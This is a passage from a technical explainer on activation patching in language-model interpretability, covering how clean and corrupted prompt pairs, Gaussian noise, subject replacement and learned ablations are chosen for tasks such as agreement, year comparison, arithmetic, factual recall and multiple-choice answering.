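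Changing one noun always changes whether the two nouns match, while changing both does not. Each edit therefore alters exactly two of three quantities (the first noun, the second noun and whether they match), so a single pair of prompts can't isolate any one of them.

Two prompt pairs can show whether a head carries the subject's number, the attractor's number, or information about whether they match. Only the subject's number changes in the first pair, and both nouns' numbers change in the second. If a head has an effect in the first pair but not the second, only the match fits, because the subject's number changes in both pairs and the attractor's number stays the same in the first. A head that carries only the attractor's number would show the reverse pattern, and a head that carries only the subject's number would have an effect in both pairs.

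A head that carries two of the quantities would normally respond to both pairs as well, so it would look like a head for the subject's number. The researcher can distinguish the two kinds of head with the remaining pair, in which only the attractor changes, because a head that carries only the subject's number has no effect there. The correct verb is "is" in both prompts of that pair, so the researcher has to report the raw change in the logit difference, as with the answer-preserving pair of names.

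### Why change both nouns

Senthil Kumar uses the edit in the last row of the table for the agreement task in *Circuit Condensation*. When the subject changes number, the attractor changes too, so the two always differ in number. The procedure also discards any pair whose prompts differ in token count, which can happen when a plural splits differently from its singular.

Changing both nouns keeps the two prompts equally difficult. A model that simply followed the nearest noun would answer "are" after "The key to the cabinets" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and would be wrong both times. If only the subject changed, the same model would get "The keys to the cabinets" right by accident. Changing both nouns also preserves the mismatch in number, so a component that only detects a mismatch has the same value in both runs, and patching it has no effect.

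The drawback is that the attractor's number now differs between the runs. Suppose a component encodes that number and pushes the verb towards it. Restoring its clean value, plural, in the run on "The keys to the cabinet" would push the model towards "are", the corrupted answer. The component would therefore have a negative patching effect, while one that encodes the subject's number would have a positive effect. In an ordinary sweep, the sign of the effect helps somewhat to tell the two apart.

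The same fact may make the task easier in Senthil Kumar's method, where removed connections carry corrupted values. If a removed connection carried the attractor's number, it would deliver "singular" to a model that should answer "is", so removing it would help. The final circuit may then need fewer components to counteract the attractor than the original model does. If the pair changed only the subject, a removed connection from "cabinets" would still mostly deliver "plural", and the circuit would have to counteract it.

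The choice of corruption also affects how to interpret the test in which Senthil Kumar removes the whole circuit. Median accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.22 on agreement, below the 0.50 expected from guessing between two verb forms, and from 0.99 to 0.52 on indirect objects. Values from the corrupted agreement prompt push the model towards the other verb form, which is the right answer to that prompt, whereas the corrupted indirect-object prompt uses a third name and favours neither candidate. The below-chance score on agreement is therefore not a sign that the agreement circuit matters more than the indirect-object circuit.

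### Start years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17". The model should complete the second year with a number above 45. They scored GPT-2 small by adding up the probabilities of all two-digit numbers above the start year and subtracting those of all the others:

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p(y) - \sum_{y \le YY} p(y)$$

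Here $YY$ is the last two digits of the start year. The score runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817.

The prompt design depends on how the model splits years into tokens. GPT-2 splits "1745" into "17" and "45", so a prompt ending in "17" leaves one token to predict. More common years, including multiples of 100 and the years of the 20th century, are single tokens. In ordinary text, the token "17" is therefore never followed by "00", and a prompt that called for this would test an unnatural continuation. Hanna and colleagues excluded all single-token years. They also restricted start years to those ending in 02 to 98, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer.

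A dataset built for one model's tokenizer can fail completely on another model. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports 100% accuracy on this task for GPT-2 small and 0% for the much larger Llama-3-8B. Llama-3 splits a year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so it has presumably never seen one two-digit token follow another, and it continues the prompt with whitespace. Its score is therefore weak evidence about whether it can compare years. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which uses the task to track a model during training, keeps only years that split into a century and a two-digit token, and it locates the second token separately in every prompt.

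For the corrupted prompt, Hanna and colleagues replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01, so a prompt with the start year 1745 became "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". A component that normally raises the scores of years above 45 will then raise the scores of years above 01, including most years from 02 to 45, all of which are wrong for the original prompt.

A random start year would often cause no error. If the corrupted year were 1760, the component would promote years above 60, which are also correct after 1745. The probability difference might hardly fall, making an important component look unimportant. With 1730, the error would be limited to the years from 31 to 45. The value 01 is below every start year in the dataset, so it always moves the answer in the direction the score can detect.

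The size of the error still depends on the clean prompt. GPT-2 puts most of its probability on the 15 to 20 years after the start year. For a start year of 1701, these are roughly 02 to 20, which are all wrong if the clean year is 1745 but nearly all correct if it is 1703. Clean prompts with early start years therefore contribute little to the average.

Using path patching with these pairs, Hanna and colleagues found that a few attention heads bring the start year to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 use it, and those in layers 9 and 10 directly raise the scores of later years. The score was 0.727, about 89% of the original, when every path outside this circuit received input from the 01 prompts. It fell to −0.366 when the circuit received the 01 input and the rest of the model received the normal prompts.

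Any peculiarity of a fixed value also affects every pair. The heads that carry the year attend to it less when it is 01 than when it is most other values, so patching from a 01 prompt can change how strongly a head attends to the year as well as which year it copies. Hanna and colleagues tested the two separately. Corrupting the inputs that determine where the heads attend reduced performance by 15%, while corrupting the content they copy from the year's position destroyed it. The result for the heads therefore still holds, but the effect of a 01 patch does not come only from the lower year.

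Random years would avoid dependence on one unusual value and would expose components that distinguish nearby years, such as 45 and 50, but they would need a different score. For 1745 and 1760, a researcher could measure the probability of the years from 46 to 60, which are correct for the first prompt and incorrect for the second. Zhang and Nanda got highly noisy results when they added noise to the year token, so replacing the year is the better choice, whether the replacement is fixed or random.

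Neither kind of replacement can show how the model decides that the answer should be a later year rather than an earlier one, because both prompts require a later year. To study this, one could naturally pair the usual prompt with "The war ended in the year 1745 and started in the year 17". But GPT-2 small incorrectly answers the second prompt with numbers above 45 too, using the same circuit, so there is no difference in output to trace. The pair would only work on a model that gets both prompts right.

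### Operands and results

Arithmetic questions allow a control that the agreement task does not. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?". Their basic pair of prompts keeps the wording and changes both operands (here, 11 and 7). They kept operands and results to 300 or below because the model splits larger numbers into several tokens.

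One arithmetic experiment patched the output of each MLP and attention layer at every position. Patching had large effects in three places: the first MLP at the operands, attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and MLPs around layer 20 at the last token. This suggests that attention moves the operands to the end of the prompt, where the MLPs calculate the result. But changing the operands normally changes the result too, so the experiment could not show whether a component carried the operands or the result.

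Stolfo and colleagues therefore built a second set of pairs in which the operands change but the result doesn't. For example, one pair uses 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, which both equal 32. Patching a component that carries the operands should still have an effect, but patching one that carries only the result should have none.

Stolfo and colleagues' measure averages the relative rise in the probability of one answer and the relative fall in that of the other. When the answers are the same, and a patch multiplies the probability of that shared answer by $x$, the measure reduces to

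$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(x + \tfrac{1}{x}\right) - 1$$

This is 0 if the probability doesn't change, and 0.25 if it halves or doubles. It now measures only how much the patch disturbs the existing answer, and no longer measures movement towards another one. We would expect patching an operand component to cause such a disturbance, because if a patch brings 25 into the question about 14 and 18, the model's numbers no longer add up to 32.

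The effects at the operands remained, and attention at the last token kept its largest effects in the same layers, but the effects of the late MLPs changed sharply. The table gives the share of the total MLP effect, measured on a logarithmic scale, that came from MLPs at the last token in the second half of each model. Goat is a version of LLaMA trained further on arithmetic.

| Model | Operands and result change | Only the operands change |
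|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, with numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| Goat | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |

This is good evidence that the late MLPs carry information about the result, but it leaves open whether they calculate it or just prepare any number for output. Stolfo and colleagues tested the second possibility with questions whose answer is already in the text, such as how many of one object Paul has when the prompt lists two kinds. The late MLPs accounted for only 8.7% of the effect there, so they are not heavily involved every time the model produces a number.

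They also kept the operands and changed the operation, from "the sum of 11 and 7" to "the product of 11 and 7". The important components were the early MLPs at the words for the operation, and the same attention layers and MLPs at the last token. The late MLPs matter in both experiments where the result changes and mostly stop mattering where it stays the same, which is what we would expect of components that carry the result.

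Hanna and colleagues recommend that a corrupted prompt differ from the original by only one or two tokens, belong to the same kind of task and have a different correct answer. This is sensible advice for finding a circuit, but applying the last condition to every experiment would rule out the pairs with equal sums, which provide the strongest evidence about what the late MLPs do.

### Choosing the second pair

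For any attribute swap, a researcher can first list every property the edit changes, including ones that seem irrelevant, and then find a second prompt pair that changes a different combination. If every pair changes either both of two properties or neither, the researcher cannot tell their effects apart.

Each prompt pair either changes a given property or leaves it fixed, so $k$ pairs can produce $2^k$ patterns. A property that no pair changes is never tested, so at most $2^k - 1$ tested properties can have distinct patterns. Two pairs can therefore separate up to three properties, which is just enough for the agreement task. This count assumes that each component carries a single property, and the third agreement pair shows why an extra pair is useful.

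The nurse prompts show how the list can guide the choice. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes at least three properties. The table gives other possible pairs.

| Pair | Pronoun the word suggests | Whether it names an occupation | Whether gender is part of its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse → man | changes | changes | changes |
| woman → man | changes | same | same |
| nurse → woman | same | changes | changes |
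| woman → waitress | same | changes | same |

The second pair separates the pronoun from the other two properties. A neuron that responds to "nurse → man" but not to "woman → man" probably doesn't represent gender in general. The third pair doesn't separate the remaining two, because "nurse" and "woman" differ in both. The fourth does, since "waitress" names an occupation and is female by definition. Vig and colleagues had "waitress", "actress" and "nun" in their list of professions but left them out when calculating the total effect, because those words specify a gender. They would be useful for a control of this kind.

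Some properties always change together within a template, so no pair of prompts from that template can separate them. In the year prompts, a start year of 45 always leaves 54 two-digit numbers above it, and a start year of 01 always leaves 98. A component that tracks the start year would therefore respond to the same edits as one that tracks how many answers are possible. Distinguishing them would require a prompt that limits the end year in some other way, for example by stating that the war was over by 1760.

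## Factual recall: adding noise to the subject or replacing it

A corrupted prompt is easy to write when the key word is a first name or a two-digit year, because there is always another word of the same length. It is harder to write one for facts about the world, whose subjects range from "Afghanistan" to "Windows Media Player", because the new subject must have the same number of tokens and an answer the model knows. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, avoided this problem by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings instead of writing a second prompt. They called the method causal tracing, a name that other researchers have since used for activation patching in general.

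### Causal tracing step by step

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To find the states that carry this fact, Meng and colleagues used the usual clean, corrupted and patched runs. In the corrupted run, they kept the text the same but added a random vector to the embedding of every token in "Space Needle". In the patched run, they did the same but restored the residual stream from the clean run at one layer and position.

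For a subject token at position $i$, the noise is

$$\tilde h_i^{(0)} = h_i^{(0)} + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0, (3\sigma)^2 I\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, measured on a sample of text. The effect of a state is the rise in the probability of "Seattle" between the corrupted run and the patched run. Meng and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten draws of noise per prompt and averaged over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knows.

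Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from about 27% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues call this the early site. They also found strong effects at the final token in the last layers, as any sweep over the residual stream does.

They then tested whether MLPs or attention layers produce the early site. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Next, they restored a clean state at that token but froze the MLP outputs there at their noised values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. An early clean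 state therefore seems to work by providing useful input to the middle MLPs.

Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They used this idea to design ROME, which changes a single fact by editing the weights of one MLP layer.

Some prompts differ from the averages. The decisive token was "Windows" for "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric". In both names, the first word already gives the model most of the information it needs.

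### What noise offers and what it costs

Adding noise requires only a prompt with its subject marked, so a program can corrupt prompts for a thousand facts of many kinds without anyone finding replacement subjects. The tokens stay the same, so the clean and corrupted runs align at every position. The experimenter also doesn't have to decide which property of the subject to change, because noise disturbs everything the name conveys.

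That last advantage is also a limitation. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, whereas noise obscures it. Patching a component that only recognises landmarks can therefore have an effect under noise but none under the swap.

Adding noise also doesn't provide a specific wrong answer to use in the logit difference. Meng and colleagues measured only the probability of the right answer. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) instead takes a wrong answer from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", it compares "Virginia" with "Milan", although nothing in the noised prompt points to Milan. In the paper's main experiment, the patch raised the right answer's logit by 0.39 on average and lowered the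 wrong one's by only 0.07, so most of the change in the logit difference came from the right answer.

### How much noise

A rough calculation suggests that adding noise with three times the embeddings' standard deviation almost never produces an embedding like a real token's. Suppose that the coordinates of an embedding vary independently around their mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. In $d$ dimensions, a typical embedding has a squared distance from the mean of about $d\sigma^2$, and the noise adds about $9d\sigma^2$. The noised embedding is therefore about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as far from the mean as a typical real one. This distance varies little between draws because GPT-2 XL's embeddings have 1,600 dimensions.

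It still points roughly towards the original, however. The cosine between the two is about $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, while the cosine between unrelated vectors in 1,600 dimensions is typically around 0.025 in size. A program that compared the noised embedding with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary could usually identify the original. On this simplified account, noise at the standard level leaves the subject recoverable but makes it hard for the model to read, because the input is unlike any it saw in training.

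This would explain why the noise has to be large. When Meng and colleagues reduced it to one standard deviation, the total effect became very small, leaving little for a patch to restore. At the usual noise level, they got similar traces when they also noised the token after the subject, or drew the noise from a distribution matched to the embeddings' mean and covariance.

Heimersheim and Nanda are more worried. They describe the method as highly sensitive to the noise level and warn that slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used can let the model recover the right answer.

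Lu and colleagues' results allow a check on a much newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any token. Lu and colleagues used the same expert in layer 44 at four noise levels, each time restoring its clean contribution at the final position. The last column below divides the third by the second.

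| Noise, in standard deviations | Drop in logit difference | Restored by the expert | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.10 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.91 | 0.41 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 0.46 | 8.1% |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.48 | 8.0% |

The raw effect is nearly five times as large with noise of four standard deviations as with one, but the expert restores about 8% of the loss in both cases. Much of the sensitivity to noise here comes from reporting the raw effect, and dividing that effect by the total loss removes this sensitivity, as long as the loss is large enough to measure reliably.

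The drop also changes little near the usual setting. Reducing the noise from three standard deviations to two shrinks the drop by 14%, and going from two to one shrinks it by a further 74%. This effect is milder than Heimersheim and Nanda's warning suggests, but Lu and colleagues had kept only facts for which noise at three standard deviations lowered the logit difference by at least 0.5. They also didn't repeat the search for the best layer and expert at each noise level, so the table can't show whether weaker noise would have led them to a different expert.

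A single draw of noise can be unusually harmful or mild. Meng and colleagues averaged over ten draws, while Lu and colleagues used one draw per fact, and used it to select facts as well as to measure effects. Selecting facts this way favours those that happened to get a harmful draw, so a fresh draw would probably show a smaller drop.

### Replacing the subject

Zhang and Nanda tested whether the early site still appears when the subject is replaced with another real subject instead of having noise added to it. They collected 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' data, matching prompts that had the same number of tokens but different answers, and named the dataset PairedFacts. One pair is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of" (football). Another pairs a prompt about the Eiffel Tower with one about Kinkakuji Temple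 in Kyoto. Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0% on these prompts.

They restored the clean outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at a time, at the last subject token. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, close to where Meng and colleagues had found it. With replacement, the peak was barely visible, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across several window sizes, the highest effect under noise was two to five times the highest under replacement. (Both methods gave large effects in the first three layers, which Zhang and Nanda set aside because the first MLP in GPT-2 matters for almost any task.)

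Part of the difference in height comes from the scale. The average logit difference on these prompts is 6.85. Because each pair is run in both directions, replacement moves this average from 6.85 to −6.85, a gap of 13.7. Noise doesn't particularly push the model towards the other answer, so its gap is probably no more than about 6.85. A patch that adds one point to the logit difference would then score 0.07 under replacement and about 0.15 under noise.

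Probability has a similar bias. Suppose a patch raises the right answer's logit by 2 and leaves the other logits unchanged. If adding noise had left that answer's probability at 10%, the patch raises it to 45%, but if replacing the subject had left it at 0.1%, the patch raises it to only 0.7%.

These differences could account for a factor of two in the logit difference and more in the probability, but they can't fully explain why the peak nearly disappears. Dividing every layer's effect by a larger gap lowers the whole curve but leaves its shape unchanged, so a peak in the logit difference should still stand out from its neighbours.

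Another possible reason is that noise can remove information that replacing the subject leaves in place. Wagner and Shula are both American sportsmen, so an MLP that registers "sportsman" may have much the same output in both runs, and patching it would do little. Under noise, restoring that MLP could help the model a good deal. Some pairs don't share a type, such as Schreckhorn, a mountain in Switzerland, and Afghanistan. If recognising the kind of subject explains the larger peak under noise, replacement should give a higher peak for these pairs than for pairs of athletes. A researcher could test this by splitting the dataset.

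The second half of Meng and colleagues' claim was about position, and replacement supports it better than noise does. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio, by probability | Ratio, by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |

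With either metric, the last subject token stands out more when the subject is replaced than when noise is added to it. With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens even have a larger combined effect than the last subject token. The evidence that a few middle layers are responsible for factual recall therefore depends heavily on using noise, unlike the evidence for the last subject token.

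The peak also depends on patching several layers together. When Zhang and Nanda patched one MLP at a time, they found at most a weak peak under either corruption. Under noise, restoring three, five or ten adjacent layers at once gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high, respectively, as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The layers may carry out a computation together, or restoring them all may stop corrupted values from re-entering between them. Either way, a peak at layer 16 is the effect of restoring a group of layers around it.

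### Whether noise breaks the mechanism

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise distorts results by pushing the model off-distribution. They looked for evidence on the indirect-object task, where the heads' roles are known. They added noise to S2, the second mention of the subject, and compared the result with the S2 swap.

In clean runs, the name movers, which copy the answer to the end, placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object (IO). Replacement preserved this pattern but reversed the two people's roles. Under noise, the heads split their attention almost evenly between the two people, with 0.26 on the IO and 0.21 on the first mention of the subject (S1).

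The split is weaker evidence than it looks, because noise on S2 also removes the repeated name. Using a third name there, as in "John and Mary … Alice", does much the same, and a model working normally would have little reason to prefer John or Mary in that sentence. Separating the two explanations would require measuring the same attention with a third name at S2.

A second test restored the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the subject. Under replacement, this gave the complete recovery reported earlier (an effect of 1.04) and nearly restored the name movers' usual attention. Under noise, the effect was only 0.49. John and Mary were both still available in the first clause, so restoring the heads should have been enough. Zhang and Nanda suggest that under noise, corrupted information also reaches the name movers by other routes.

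They also found a head whose effect had the wrong sign. On clean prompts, head 0.10 attends from S2 to S1 and helps signal that the name has occurred before. Under noise, this attention largely disappeared, and restoring the head's clean output made the right answer less likely. We would expect noise to do the most damage to this head because it is in the first layer and reads the noised embedding directly. The sweep with replacement did not show this negative effect.

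Still, the practical difference on this task was small. Scored by logit difference, noise on S2 detected every head that replacement detected, plus 3.0, a duplicate-token head. Noise probably detected 3.0 because it removed the repetition, whereas replacing S2 with the IO does not remove it. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted S1 and the IO, the two methods detected the same five heads by logit difference. Scored by probability, noise detected all three name movers and replacement detected only one.

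More general evidence about abnormal inputs, from a different kind of experiment, supports the same conclusion. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, edited movie-review sentences and measured how surprising the edited versions were under a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They counted a sentence as off-distribution if it was more surprising than 99% of the originals. For the instruction-tuned model, masking important words made at least 93% of sentences off-distribution, while fluent rewrites made 1% to 11% off-distribution. For a copy fine-tuned on the reviews, no method made more than 2.3% of sentences off-distribution.

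The percentages come from tests of masks and deletions, so they don't apply to Gaussian noise. But the contrast between the two copies suggests that an edit can be abnormal for one model and harmless for another. A result about noise in GPT-2 small may therefore not hold for a model with different training.

Values taken from real inputs largely avoid the problem. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how models compensate for damage, calls resampling activations from other inputs probably the most principled kind of ablation, because each value occurs naturally. Miller and colleagues also prefer resampled or averaged activations to noise and zeros.

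### Years, docstrings and sums

Neither method gave consistently sharper results on the other tasks that Zhang and Nanda tried.

They swept the attention heads of GPT-2 small over 300 prompts on the task of naming a year later than the start year. Replacing the year's last two digits with 01 gave clear results, and four of the five heads this found by logit difference (6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1) matched those found in earlier, more careful studies. Adding noise to the same token gave the noisy results mentioned earlier, with a mostly different set of heads, although both methods found 7.10, 9.1 and 10.4 by logit difference. Noise missed 6.9 and 8.11, and it gave head 6.1 a negative effect by logit difference but a positive one by probability.

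The docstring task uses a small four-layer model that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. With logit difference as the metric, replacing that name in the function's definition identified four heads at the last token. Adding noise identified seven there, another four with negative effects, and two early heads at other positions. Heads 3.0 and 3.6, which move the argument name to the last token, appeared under both methods and every metric. With probability as the metric, both methods found only these two heads at the last token.

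The pattern from factual recall reversed on arithmetic. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J two worked examples and a third problem to complete, corrupted the third problem's operands, and patched one MLP at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, replacing the operands with other random numbers gave a peak up to 4 times sharper than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. The larger gap under replacement should lower the peak, so the gap can't fully explain how the two methods differ. Zhang and Nanda offer no theory that predicts the reversal.

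They also examined the metric Stolfo and colleagues used for arithmetic, which divides by the right answer's probability in the corrupted run. Replacement makes that probability tiny, so the division greatly magnifies the peak. This partly explains the sharp peaks in Stolfo and colleagues' results, but their comparison between pairs with equal and unequal sums doesn't depend only on the peak's height.

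### A learned blank

Replacing the subject requires a second subject to swap in, and adding noise risks putting the model in abnormal states. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) tries to avoid both problems by replacing the subject's embeddings with a learned constant vector. The vector is the same for every subject, so it contains no information about which subject was in the prompt.

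On GPT-2 XL, the learned constant removed more information than noise did. The right answer's average probability was 30.6% on clean prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the learned constant. The paper therefore classes noise as a partial ablation, which fits the calculation that a noised embedding still points towards the original.

The constant also showed more clearly which layers' attention matters at the last token. With the constant, restoring attention in layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the best group of five layers under noise recovered 20.2%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 averaged 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

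The peak is high partly because training chooses a separate constant for each restored component to make the patched run as accurate as possible. The low scores are more informative, because the middle attention layers recovered almost nothing even with a constant trained to raise their scores. Some of their 7.0% under noise may therefore come from repairing the general disturbance rather than from supplying the fact. The drawback of this method is that every component needs its own round of training.

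### Noise and replacement in current research

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement whenever possible and accept noise where the tokens don't align or the subject has no close counterpart. They say they don't consider earlier results from noise illusory or overly inflated, although they think noise could conceivably produce illusory results. Their largest model was GPT-J, from 2021, with 6 billion parameters, and they patched only from clean to corrupted runs. Their numbers are best treated as a record of older models and a reason to try both methods on a newer one.

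Researchers studying factual knowledge still use noise, although it was rarely used by 2024, according to Heimersheim and Nanda. Their description is broadly true of work on circuits. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) describes causal tracing as a central framework for interpretability and knowledge editing, and several papers from 2026 closely follow Meng and colleagues' procedure. One likely reason is that repeating the original experiment is the easiest way to find out whether a new kind of model recalls facts as GPT-2 does.

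*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds noise to the subject in models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. With noise at three standard deviations, all four models tested, which included two types, again showed the early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs. The paper divides each effect by the loss the noise caused, because this loss varied widely between models.

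Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, traced facts in SpiritLM, a model that accepts both text and speech. They found the usual pattern for text, but it was much weaker and more spread out for spoken prompts. They report the raw rise in probability, so the pattern could be weaker for speech partly because the model gave the correct answer a lower probability before noise was added.

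Noise is also convenient when a matching prompt would take a lot of work to write. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) studies how models judge sources, and adds noise to a whole passage attributed to an analyst, averaging over ten draws. Writing a second passage of the same length, with each part in the same place, would be much more laborious than replacing a landmark. Some of these passages barely affected the model's estimate, so the scores had denominators near zero and the paper had to cap extreme values. *PRISM Edit* (2026) studies facts that change over time, and adds noise to the subject and the date separately to compare how each contributes to the answer.

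The word "counterfactual" can mislead in this literature. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for a run on "Steve Jobs was the founder of" with heavy noise added to the embeddings. The noise doesn't replace Jobs with another founder, so the run has no correct answer of its own.

A researcher who uses noise can at least check whether a patch supplies the particular fact. Lu and colleagues did this by patching in the same expert's contribution from a prompt about a different fact. The matching contribution raised the logit difference by 0.46, while the mismatched one lowered it by 0.03. If clean activations helped only by making a disturbed run more normal, the mismatched ones should have helped too. This partly answers the off-distribution objection, but it can't show that the rest of the noised run behaved normally.

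The same control is useful with real prompts. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares activations from a matched prompt with those from a prompt that has the same rule but different tokens. Any effect that remains when the tokens change must come from something that doesn't depend on the specific tokens.

Other recent work uses existing pairs of examples. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) patches between two examples with different correct answers. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score responses, uses the preferred and rejected responses in its preference data as the clean and corrupted inputs.

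van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, reject noise explicitly because it takes the model off-distribution. They study a transformer that writes mathematical formulas to fit data, and compare average activations with activations from altered formulas. Averages gave the most reliable circuits. Replacing a token with its closest relative was sometimes too weak a corruption. When they patched every component with values from a formula that had cosine in place of sine, sine was still among the model's top three guesses 70% of the time. With average activations, it never was.

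## Multiple-choice questions and paired entities: separating position, symbol and content

The patching effect uses the counterfactual prompt's right answer only as one end of a scale. A researcher can learn more from that answer by choosing the two prompts so that each theory about a component predicts a different answer from the patched model, as in the test that separated the subject's position from the subject's name. Multiple-choice questions suit this approach because the right option has a position in the list, a letter and a text, and a component could carry any of them.

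### Predicting the answer to a patch

The test takes four steps:

1. Write down the algorithm that the model supposedly follows, and name its intermediate variables.
2. Work through this algorithm on the clean prompt, but give one variable the value it has on the counterfactual prompt. The result is the predicted answer.
3. Choose the part of the model that supposedly holds the variable, and patch it from the counterfactual run into the clean run.
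4. Check whether the model gives the predicted answer.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers by adding the units, carrying a 1 if necessary, and then adding the tens. The clean prompt is "17+25=" and the counterfactual prompt is "30+47=". In the clean sum, 7 + 5 = 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In the counterfactual sum, 0 + 7 = 7, so the carry is 0. Working through the clean sum with a carry of 0 gives 32. If patching a component makes the model answer 32, that component probably holds the carry, because 32 is wrong for both prompts.

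A single pair could succeed by luck, so researchers report the share of pairs on which the patched model and the altered algorithm agree. They call this share the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x') \in D} \big[\, A_{V \leftarrow V(x')}(x) = M_{h \leftarrow h(x')}(x) \,\big]$$

$D$ is the set of pairs of a clean prompt $x$ and a counterfactual prompt $x'$. $A$ is the algorithm's answer when variable $V$ takes its counterfactual value, and $M$ is the model's answer when activation $h$ takes its counterfactual value. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

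Scores for the carry were low. The best method reached 65% in Llama-3.1 8B, compared with 45% for patching the whole residual stream at one position, and no method got above 44% in Gemma-2 2B. Perhaps these models don't carry a 1 the way the algorithm assumes, or perhaps they do and the methods failed to isolate it.

### A four-option question by hand

Take the clean prompt "The mug is green. What colour is the mug?", with the options A red, B blue, C black and D green. The right answer is D. A plausible algorithm has three variables:

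- The content is the colour that the question asks for, here green.
- The position is the place in the list where that colour appears, here 4.
- The letter is the one printed at that place, here D, and the model outputs it.

The algorithm computes each variable from the one before. If a patch changes the content, the rest of the algorithm looks up the new colour in the clean list. If it changes the position, the algorithm reads off the clean letter at the new position. If it changes the letter, the algorithm outputs the new letter directly.

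The table shows four counterfactual prompts. Its last three columns give the answer the patched model should produce if the component carries only the position, only the letter or only the content. If the patch has no effect, the answer stays D.

| Edit | Counterfactual prompt | Its right answer | Position | Letter | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the letters | Green mug: C red, D blue, A black, B green | B | D | B | D |
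| Move the right option | Green mug: A red, B green, C black, D blue | B | B | B | D |
| Change the content | Black mug: A red, B blue, C green, D black | D | D | D | C |
| Change all three | Black mug: B black, C red, D blue, A green | B | A | B | C |

Changing the letters exposes a component that carries the letter, but not one that carries position or content. Moving the right option, which seems the most natural edit, can't separate position from letter, because the second option is labeled B in both prompts. Changing the content requires changing the options too. If the mug became black and the options stayed the same, the right answer would move to C, and all three theories would predict C.

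In the last pair, each theory corresponds to a different answer: A for position, B for letter, C for content and D for no effect. If a program chose the position, letter and colour of the right option independently at random, only 6 of the 64 combinations (about 9%) would give four different answers.

A and C are stronger evidence than B because they are wrong for both prompts, like "John" in the answer-preserving pair of names. B is the right answer to the counterfactual prompt, so a patch that copied a finished answer would also produce it. This is unavoidable because the model outputs the letter.

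Shuffling the option letters may also disturb the model. Wong and colleagues found that it substantially rearranged the internal states of Qwen3-8B, which suggests the model mixes an option's position in the list with its letter's position in the alphabet. The states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct depended more on the order of the list.

### Swapping the letters or the texts

Wong and colleagues used two counterfactuals with these two models. One swaps the correct option's letter with another option's, and the other swaps the two options' texts. Suppose the object is white and the clean options include "(A) white" in first place and "(C) black" in third. Swapping the letters gives "(C) white" in first place and "(A) black" in third. Swapping the texts gives "(A) black" in first place and "(C) white" in third. Both swaps change the correct answer from A to C.

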